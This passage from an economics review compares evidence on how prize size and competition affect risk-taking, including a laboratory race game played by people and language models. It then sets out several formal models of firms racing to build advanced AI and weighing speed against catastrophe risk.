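| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
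| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

At every level of risk, some people almost always chose Safe and others almost always chose Unsafe, a spread that averages hide. Most models varied less. Some models also responded much more strongly to the penalty than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%.

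A short description in the prompt could change a model's choices more than the rules of the game did. When Pham and colleagues raised the executive's described risk tolerance from the lowest to the highest of six levels, Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Such a description works as an instruction, so the increase is weak evidence about any risk preference a model might have of its own.

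How well the models understood the game is also unclear. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. The larger models may have done better, but they were not given the same test, so their choices are weak evidence of deliberate strategy.

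In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The number of players also changed the payoffs in each round, so even a consistent trend would not have isolated the effect of competition. When GPT-5-nano had no description of its executive, it chose Unsafe more often in last place than in the lead (33% versus 20%). With the most risk-tolerant descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal happened because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in the lead, a problem that also affects the human results.

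### From rank, speed and quality to accident risk

Little of the evidence concerns both a change in prizes and a change in accidents.

| What differed | Study | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between prizes | Motor racing, Becker and Huselid | Performance and safe driving | Better performance and less safe driving with wider gaps |
| Gaps between prizes | Poker, Lee | Risky play | Players adjusted to the gaps, especially to possible losses |
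| Pay gap at the top | Companies, Kini and Williams | Variability of results | More variable with larger gaps |
| Size of the reward, and with it the number of rivals | Protein structures, Hill and Stein | Speed and quality | Faster and worse work on important projects |
| Value of being first | Consortia and other laboratories, Hill and Stein | Speed and quality | Less decline in quality where priority mattered less |
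| Chance of a rival | Survey experiment, Hill and Stein | Planned time and checks | Much less time, slightly fewer checks |
| Rank | Weightlifting, Genakos and Pagliero | Weight attempted | Most risk just behind the leaders |
| Rank | Mutual funds, several studies | Volatility | Conflicting results, partly explained by fear of dismissal |
| Closeness of rivals | Motor racing, Bothner and colleagues | Crashes | More crashes when rivals threatened to overtake |
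| Maximum penalty | Laboratory race, Fernández Domingos and Han | Unsafe choices | No difference between 60% and 90% |
| Maximum penalty and type of player | Language models, Pham and colleagues | Unsafe choices | Large differences between models |

The results on rank apply least well to firms, because they concern variance more than accidents. Lifters can also see the standings, whereas a company developing a secret product may not know whether it is ahead, much like the scientists in Hill and Stein's model.

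The trade-off between speed and quality is closer to accident risk, because a firm in a hurry can cut back on tests just as a scientist can cut back on refining a protein structure. But the discoverer of a mediocre structure still gets most of the credit, and other researchers have to improve it. In terms of the earlier model, the winner keeps the prize even after an accident. The protein studies are therefore most relevant to firms that can collect their profits before any faults appear, or whose faults mainly harm other people.

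In the laboratory race, a winner who had an accident lost the prize, but a player who came second was not at risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing someone who always chose Unsafe could do better by losing. Choosing Safe in the first of nine rounds and Unsafe afterwards would bring 16.6 points, compared with an average of 6.8 for a tie. A real firm that cuts corners can have an accident whether or not it is winning, so it is more like the racing drivers.

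Players in the laboratory also began the race with no business to protect, and they earned few points along the way compared with the prize. Scientists have reputations to lose, but Hill and Stein did not compare them by how much they had at stake. The fund managers who feared dismissal most resemble firms with existing rents, and the danger of losing their jobs reversed the usual response to falling behind. None of these studies varied the prize and the existing rents together, so the model's prediction about the prize-to-rent ratio remains untested.

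## Models of a single contest to build advanced AI first

No race to build advanced AI has finished yet, so researchers have studied such races mainly with models. In most of these models, an accident does far more damage than in the contests described so far. If a scientist rushes and publishes a poor protein structure, someone else can redo it, but a developer that rushes to build a very powerful AI might ruin everyone, including its rivals.

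### Enmity as a prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build advanced AI first. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety doesn't matter, because they never finish.

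Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

The name suggests hostility, but *e* is also the prize, since a safe winner gets *e* more than each loser. The remaining 1 − *e* is what a loser keeps if there is no disaster. It plays the part of existing rents, though it covers everything the team values and not only profits. In terms of the rents *V* and prize *W* of the earlier model,

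*e* = *W* / (*V* + *W*).

With rents of 10, a prize of 40 gives an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, and a prize of 1,000 gives 0.99. Enmity rises with the ratio of the prize to rents but stays below 1 as long as losers keep something.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the race comes down to the leader and the runner-up. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff is then also about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It holds back as long as

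*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. The table shows what this result implies for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity *e* | Prize-to-rent ratio | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 75% |
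| 1 | Losers keep nothing | 0.2 | 80% |

When *e* is 0.4, for example, the runner-up has an expected payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes the leader with a safety of 0.3 or lets the leader win and receives 0.6 with a probability of one half.

The leader takes these risks to discourage overtaking, which becomes more tempting as the prize grows. A leader that is far enough ahead (Δ at least as large as *e*) can ignore the threat and be completely safe. But if two teams are level, neither takes any precautions, however small the prize. The firms in the earlier model were also level, yet they took no risk until the prize was more than twice their rents. The results differ because a small shortcut only slightly improved those firms' odds, while here even the smallest shortcut decides a level race.

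### What teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions makes up for even the largest possible difference in capability. If *μ* is 5, capability matters much more than shortcuts.

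When *n* teams know nothing, each chooses a safety of *μ*/(*en*), up to 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, where *s* is the team's safety. But the cut also adds danger in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. Teams that know their own capability *x* choose *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases.

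| Range of capability *μ* | Enmity *e* | Teams | Disaster if teams know nothing | Disaster if each knows its own capability | Disaster if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Teams are always safest when they know no one's position, including their own. But more knowledge doesn't always mean more danger, contrary to the paper's abstract. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, teams that know every team's position are safer than teams that know only their own.

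When capability matters a lot, full knowledge is the most dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, but it then wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which is unlikely. With full knowledge, even a very capable leader takes risks if one rival is close behind. Adding teams makes a close rival more likely, so going from two teams to five raises the risk under full knowledge from 10% to 22% (last column). It also makes it less likely that every team is weak, so the risk when teams know only their own capability falls from 3% to 1% (the column before).

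In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If so, the race would become more dangerous as developers learned where they stood.

### Two models that disagree about the number of firms

Economists have since reached opposite conclusions about whether more competitors make an AI race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. A disaster strikes everyone if the loosest version crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, the competitors contend for a prize, and those with looser versions are more likely to win. An exponent *α* measures how decisive that advantage is.

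Polborn counts a disaster as −1, surviving without the prize as 0, and winning as *π*, so *π* is the prize-to-rent ratio. If danger rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of disaster with *N* equal competitors in the least risky equilibrium is

*απ*(*N* − 1) / [*απ*(*N* − 1) + *N*(*N* + *π*)].

With two competitors and an *α* of 3, the chance is 7% when the prize is a tenth of what a disaster would destroy, 33% when the two are equal, and 56% when the prize is ten times as large. It never exceeds 60%. As in the earlier model, further increases in the prize add less and less risk.

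The chance of disaster can depend more on how decisive an advantage is than on the size of the prize. If *α* is 30, that chance is 42% even for the smallest of these prizes. Each competitor then accepts a large risk of losing ten times what it could win, because a slightly looser version would almost settle the contest in its favor.

One competitor's caution achieves little in this model. A competitor with tighter restrictions than its rivals can loosen them to match without adding danger, so all competitors end up with equally loose restrictions. The competitor that most wants to win determines how loose they are. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because no competitor can reduce the danger alone.

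Polborn shows that for prizes no larger than what a disaster would destroy, disaster is most likely with two competitors. In the example with an *α* of 30, going from two competitors to ten reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 21%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. For larger prizes, adding competitors can make disaster more likely. With an *α* of 3 and a prize ten times what a disaster would destroy, going from two competitors to five raises the chance from 56% to 62%.

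Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more dangerous when more firms compete. AGI here means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom," a catastrophe that affects everyone. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

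They also identify a critical market size. If there are fewer firms than this, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk of doom. If there are more, it can expect to lose, but the firms race anyway.

A simpler example, with invented numbers and no element of time, produces both results. There are *N* firms with equal resources. If a firm that puts 20% of its resources into speed wins, it causes doom with a probability of 20%, and so on for other percentages. Its chance of winning is proportional to the square of that percentage. A firm's owners gain *W* from winning safely and nothing from a rival's safe win, and they lose *L* if anyone causes doom. In equilibrium,

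chance of doom = 2(*N* − 1)*W* / [2(*N* − 1)*W* + *N*(*W* + *L*)].

In the table, *L* is 300. The "value" is what the winning firm's owners can expect, compared with a world in which nobody builds AGI.

| Firms | Chance of doom, prize of 100 | Value, prize of 100 | Chance of doom, prize of 200 | Value, prize of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 35% | 26 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | 38% | 13 |
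| 6 | 29% | −18 | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | 42% | −9 |

Adding firms makes this contest more dangerous because a firm's shortcuts can cause doom only if that firm wins. Going from two equal firms to ten lowers each firm's chance of winning from a half to a tenth, which cuts the expected harm from a small shortcut by 80%. But the amount by which the shortcut improves the firm's chance of winning falls by only 64%. In Polborn's 2025 model, the loosest version can destroy everyone even if its maker would have lost, so the expected harm from a shortcut falls much less as the number of rivals grows.

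With four firms and a prize of 100, a firm's owners lose 9 on average if their firm wins and 82 if a rival wins. Withdrawing would leave them worse off, because the other three firms would carry on with a 25% chance of doom. Owners who withdrew would lose 75 on average, compared with 64 if they stayed in. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda gives the same reason for staying in. Firms outside the market suffer from doom too, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

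Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors assume that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. In the simpler example, doubling the prize raises the chance of doom at every market size and raises the critical size from three firms to six. If the prize is as large as the loss from doom, there is no critical size, and the winner's owners can expect to gain no matter how many firms compete. A larger prize can therefore make the race both more dangerous to the public and more attractive to the firms.

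In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of doom reverses when the industry passes the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then increase both speed and safety. Rationing computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may be one reason firms in a race sometimes ask for regulation.

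### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a contest with *T* rounds and a prize *W* for finishing first. (The symbols differ from those in the paper.) The rules resemble those of the laboratory race described earlier. In each round, the two players share a benefit *b* from the products they have so far, and being safe costs *c*. Being unsafe makes a player faster by a factor *q*. A player that is always unsafe has a chance *p* of a setback that takes away everything it has earned, including any prize.

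Each player in this model is always safe, is always unsafe, or begins safely and then repeats the opponent's last move. Players tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than work out the best strategy. Han and colleagues calculated how common each strategy becomes in a population of 100.

Payoffs in the model are average earnings per round, so the prize adds *W*/*T*. When *W*/*T* is much larger than *b*, the payoffs depend almost entirely on the prize and are approximately as follows.

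| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | *W*/(2*T*) | 0 |
| Unsafe player | (1 − *p*)*qW*/*T* | (1 − *p*)*qW*/(2*T*) |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*q*. For safe play to spread, it has to earn more than unsafe play against an even mixture of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*q*). If being unsafe makes a player 50% faster (*q* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between the two thresholds, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would be better off if all played safe.

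The size of the prize multiplies every payoff in the table, so it appears in neither condition. Doubling an already dominant prize has no effect, just as it had none for the firms without rents.

A larger prize can matter when the players also earn a good living along the way. In the paper's main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *q* is 1.5, and an unsafe player has a 10% chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's benefit. In a population with only always-safe and always-unsafe players, the payoffs in the paper imply three cases:

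- If the chance of a setback is below about 56%, unsafe play spreads whatever the prize.
- If it is above 78%, safe play spreads whatever the prize.
- In between, safe play spreads if the prize is small and unsafe play spreads if it is large.

At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe play starts to spread when the prize per round (*W*/*T*) rises above about 0.46. In a race of 100 rounds, raising the prize from 40 to 50 would make unsafe play spread, while raising it from 10,000 to 20,000 would make no difference. Shortening the race has the same effect as enlarging the prize, because only *W*/*T* matters. When Han and colleagues held the prize at 10,000 and varied the number of rounds at the same setback risk, unsafe play dominated short races and the two more careful strategies dominated long ones.

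They also concluded that regulators should leave a short race alone when the setback risk is below the lower threshold, because the players do better by being unsafe. This conclusion counts only what the players earn, so if a setback also injured people outside the race, regulation could be justified at a much lower risk. With more than two players, unsafe play spreads against everyone's interest over a wider range, since one unsafe player can beat a group of safe ones.

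### Who suffers the disaster

| Model | Who suffers | Does the winner lose the prize? | What players have apart from the prize | Effect of a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone | Yes | What a loser keeps, 1 − *e* | More risk, unless the leader is far ahead or the teams are level |
| Polborn | Everyone | Yes | Survival, worth 1 | More risk, up to a limit |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | Yes | Whatever doom would destroy | More risk in the simpler example above |
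| Han and colleagues | The unsafe player, in the main version | Yes | Earnings from each round | None if the prize already dominates, otherwise sometimes more unsafe play |

In the earlier model, sharing the disaster didn't change how much risk the firms took. It does in the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, because only the winner can cause a disaster. A runner-up that holds back doesn't escape the danger and has to live with the leader's level of safety. If a disaster harmed only the winner, the runner-up could be sure of 1 − *e* by holding back, and the leader could choose a safety of 1 − *e* + Δ. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.4, the leader's safety would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. (In some models where developers also choose when to move, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision.)

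No firm in these models has an established business that only its own accident would destroy, comparable to a bank's franchise. Han's players start with nothing. In the other models, a disaster destroys everything a loser would have kept, and profits may be a small part of that. If an AI developer's owners already expect that a disaster would kill them, higher profits from its existing products would hardly make it more careful. If a rival's victory would take those profits away, they become part of the prize and raise *e*. Sharing the winner's gains with the losers would lower *e*.

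### Whether safety slows a developer down

All four models assume that a developer gives up speed or performance to be safer. The main objection is that safety is often part of what makes a product good. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the Armstrong model, one participant argued that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies' investments in safety are hard to separate from improvements in quality, so fierce competition should make these companies invest heavily in preventing many types of accident.

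Where this is true, the size of the prize may not matter. In the earlier model, firms took no risk, however large the prize, if each percentage point of accident risk added half a point or less to their chance of winning. The teams in Armstrong's model also take few risks when capability matters much more than shortcuts.

The reply is that some precautions do take time and bring no commercial benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that firms neglect research into rare catastrophes even while they work hard on ordinary reliability. Its evidence includes reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports suggest a conflict between speed and safety but don't show how much time the companies gained. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rapid development is itself dangerous because it leaves less room for caution and gives society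 less time to adapt.

The models therefore apply better to precautions that customers don't notice than to those they do. A company whose chatbot keeps giving wrong answers will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the fault. If it spends an extra month checking whether the same system could help someone build a weapon, it delays the launch, and most customers will never notice the difference.

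## Models in which AI developers choose their speed over time

An AI company can slow down when its systems begin to look dangerous, see whether its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. Economists have recently begun to model AI races that unfold over time and can end in disaster for every competitor. They disagree about whether the prospect of disaster makes any company slow down, largely because they make different assumptions about how a rival will respond when one does.

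### When the cost of a disaster drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan describes two players, which could be companies or countries, that are both able to deploy AGI and choose only when to do it. Waiting leaves more time for safety research, so the probability *s* that the system is safe rises as time passes. The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. A safe system is worth *W*, of which the follower receives a share *x* and the leader the rest. An unsafe system costs each player *L*. (The symbols differ from those in the paper.) On average, the players end up with

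leader: *s*(1 − *x*)*W* − (1 − *s*)*L* − *I*

follower: *sxW* − (1 − *s*)*L*.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *s*)*L*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

*s*(1 − 2*x*)*W* > *I*,

however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 10, each player would lose 200 in a disaster, and the follower gets nothing. A player then prefers to lead if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each player wants to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. The leader expects a gain only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region" because players in it deploy first even though they expect to lose. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 raises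 the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so the region widens and no player becomes more willing to wait.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid a war, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI race, a player that holds back is still exposed to a disaster caused by the leader.

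This depends on what the rival would do if a player held back. Tan calculates the follower's payoff by assuming that the rival would deploy immediately, with a system equally likely to be safe. If the rival would wait too, the player should compare a loss of 18 with no loss, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because he is modeling a race that is already under way. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who let players choose whether to race, found that cooperation can be stable if the loss from a disaster would exceed the advantage of moving first.

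The cost of disaster also matters if the players expect different levels of safety. Suppose one believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. By going first, it reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 to it. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing. The more it fears a disaster, the more eager it becomes. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot," a limited disaster that makes everyone fear a larger one, would slow the race. (By the same reasoning, a player that trusted its rival's system more than its own would have a reason to hold back.)

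Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of going first, because whatever the leader gives up goes to the follower. The suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches

*x* = (1 − *s*)*L* / (*I* + 2(1 − *s*)*L*).

In the example, the required share is about 44%. With that share, players deploy only if AGI is worth at least 112.5, which is also the value at which the two of them together can expect to gain. The required share rises toward one half as the disaster gets worse, so for a catastrophic risk the players would have to split the prize almost equally.

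Tan also considers making the leader liable for twice the cost that a disaster would impose on each player. This would raise the deployment threshold to the same 112.5, but the money would have to be set aside in advance, and he acknowledges that nobody could provide twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

### Firms that can match each other's speed

Two firms that can watch each other may do better. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the strongest formal argument so far that the fear of losing profits can restrain rivals without government intervention. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up.

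Each firm in their model can choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) at any moment. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It advances by itself at a steady speed *g*, which is less than one. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow as that firm moves further above it.

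Until then, both firms earn profits from what they have already built. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. A disaster would destroy these profits, which grow as the race goes on.

Fudenberg and Koh examine two patterns of behavior. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms advance to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed to catch up, while the leader stops at a point it chooses and waits for its rival or the threshold. Tied firms above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that they would lose more by waiting than from the danger.

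Suppose, for example, that *α* is 10% a year, *β* is 6%, the threshold moves at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 6% a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4% a year. If both pace, their profits grow by only 2%, so pacing together costs each firm 2 percentage points of growth. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 5 points, because its own progress halves while its rival's continues to take away customers. These two costs are the cutoffs in the model:

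(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 2% and (1 − *g*)*α* = 5%.

The next table assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. It gives the value of a firm that currently earns a profit of 1 a year and is tied with its rival on the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 33.3 | 25 | Racing |
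| 3% a year | 20 | 25 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% a year | 12.5 | 25 | Pacing |

When the hazard is below 2%, both firms prefer racing, and no threat or promise can make pacing an equilibrium of this kind. Above 5%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, each firm wants to do what the other does. Pacing can last because if one firm speeds up, its rival sees this and speeds up too. The first firm gets no useful lead, and both end up in a race worth 20 instead of 25. Racing can also last, because a firm that slows down alone gives up 5 points of growth to avoid a hazard of 3%. If the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

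In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's caution helps protect its rents, even though a disaster would hit both firms, because each firm's caution keeps the other cautious. This requires no contract, goodwill or concern for the public. They also show that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it, provided that pacing is worth more to both than racing. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium.

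Tan's players could not protect themselves by waiting because the rival was about to deploy anyway. Here, a firm that holds back can prevent the disaster, so the harm from the disaster no longer cancels out when the firm compares going ahead with holding back.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the hazard is greater or owners are more patient. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8% and 2%, and firms facing a hazard of 3% would have one possible equilibrium instead of two. Patience matters only if the hazard grows as the firms pull further ahead of the threshold, because patient owners care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

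Firms that start too late may not pace at all. With a hazard of 3%, tied firms in the example pause only if they are less than about 2.5 years of full-speed progress above the threshold. Beyond that, they prefer to keep racing rather than wait about five years for safety to catch up.

The firms also count only their own profits. A hazard of 1% a year is "low" in this model, but it adds up to a 39% chance of disaster if the firms race for 50 years. Cooperation is not always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions, firms can earn more by taking turns to make risky advances than by pacing. The example meets those conditions at a hazard of 3%.

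Multiplying both firms' profits by ten leaves the cutoffs unchanged, because they depend only on growth rates. If a firm's own progress becomes more profitable (*α* rises), both cutoffs rise and racing becomes harder to prevent. If a rival's progress becomes more damaging (*β* rises), any given lead also produces a wider gap between the firms' profits, but the lower cutoff falls, because racing together is less rewarding when each firm's progress cancels more of the other's. When *β* is 8%, for example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 1% instead of 2%. A greater advantage from being ahead can therefore make restraint easier, provided that each firm can see and match the other's moves.

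### Hidden progress

AI companies usually develop a system internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by having each firm deploy a fixed time after it develops, and letting its rival see only what it has deployed. A firm can then leave the pacing path and build a lead before its rival notices. The rival will respond by racing, but it cannot exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap.

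A longer lag makes the secret lead larger and more tempting. In the example, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 3% with any lag up to about nine years, because even a fairly large lead does not make up for the danger. At a hazard of 2.1%, just above the lower cutoff, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about ten months. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, as in a much faster-moving industry, these lags would be one-tenth as long. Above the upper cutoff of 5%, firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag, because a firm on the threshold would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

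Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest "embedded evaluators," independent experts who work inside a company and track what it is developing. In their model, though, a system creates neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. If unreleased systems can also cause a disaster, the model leaves out some of the harms of secrecy.

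Slowing down is a more serious commitment in a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops developing can never restart and danger comes only from further development. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will want to stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps creating danger.

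The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Tan also expects better monitoring to have mixed effects, for a different reason. While both players are far from success, monitoring can reassure them that they have time for safety research. But if a player learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no such last-minute rush, because its race has no end. The more the real race resembles Tan's, with a decisive prize at the end, the less a threat of future racing can achieve.

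One example in *Racing to Ruin* separates the size of a prize from how strongly it depends on being ahead. The firms share a market whose value grows at a rate *b* as they progress, and *γ* measures how strongly a firm's share depends on its lead. The firms stop no later than the point at which the hazard reaches

*b* + *γ*/2.

With the paper's value of 0.3 for *b*, developers stop by a hazard of 0.3 if they always split the market equally (*γ* = 0) and by a hazard of 0.8 if *γ* is 1. Making the whole market ten times as valuable does not change these limits. Tournament theory drew the same distinction, between how a prize is split and how large it is, for variance.

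### How much danger a lab accepts to save a month

Li Gan (2026), not the Gan who studied Texas thrifts, returns to a race with a finish line in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The share for safety is fixed, and each lab chooses its share for capability research only once. A smaller share for capability research delays the lab's arrival at the end of the period, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs the lab's exposure to the dangers of systems it already has.

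If a catastrophe occurs at any lab, all of them get nothing. Otherwise every lab keeps an enterprise value *B*, and one also wins a prize *P*. *B* corresponds to existing rents, except that labs receive it at the end and earlier earnings don't count. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by e^*k*, where *k* is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates. When *k* is 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

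Suppose that *N* equal labs are moving at the same pace. Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. Let *v* be the amount by which it would fall if every lab took one month longer. If only one lab slows down, the fall is *v*/*N*. That lab bears two costs:

- It receives everything a month later, which costs it a fraction *r* of its value, where *r* is the monthly discount rate.
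- Its chance of winning, which was 1/*N*, falls by *k*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by *P* and dividing by the lab's expected value, *B* + *P*/*N*, gives a loss of *k*(*N* − 1)*P* / [*N*(*P* + *NB*)].

The lab accepts the delay if *v*/*N* is at least as large as the sum of these two fractions. Multiplying everything by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*v* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*P* / (*P* + *NB*).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the benefit of a month's delay must exceed. If a common rule slowed all the labs together, no lab's chance of winning would change and the labs would count the whole reduction in hazard, so the threshold would be only *r*.

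Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *k* of 0.075 and a prize of three times *B*. For the smaller and larger prizes in the table, the hurdles follow from the formula, and the research shares and risks come from Gan's sensitivity checks.

| Prize | Hurdle for one month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *B* | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
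| 3 times *B* | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times *B* | 12.0% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

With a hurdle of 8.3%, a lab delays another month only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A cut of that size would lower a 75% risk of catastrophe to about 73%. The lab refuses smaller improvements because it would bear the full loss from its own delay but contribute only a third of the reduction.

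The prize *P* and the enterprise value *B* affect the hurdle only through their ratio, so making both ten times as large leaves it unchanged. If *B* is zero, the hurdle is 15.75% for any prize. Otherwise, it approaches 15.75% as the prize grows. The illustrative two-firm model had the same features, even though its firms chose accident risk directly and these labs choose how fast to work.

### What the contest adds to the danger

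Gan compares the race with two alternatives. In one, the labs still choose separately but a lottery awards the prize, so speed does not help anyone win it. In the other, a common rule sets the research share that is best for the three labs together.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
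| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

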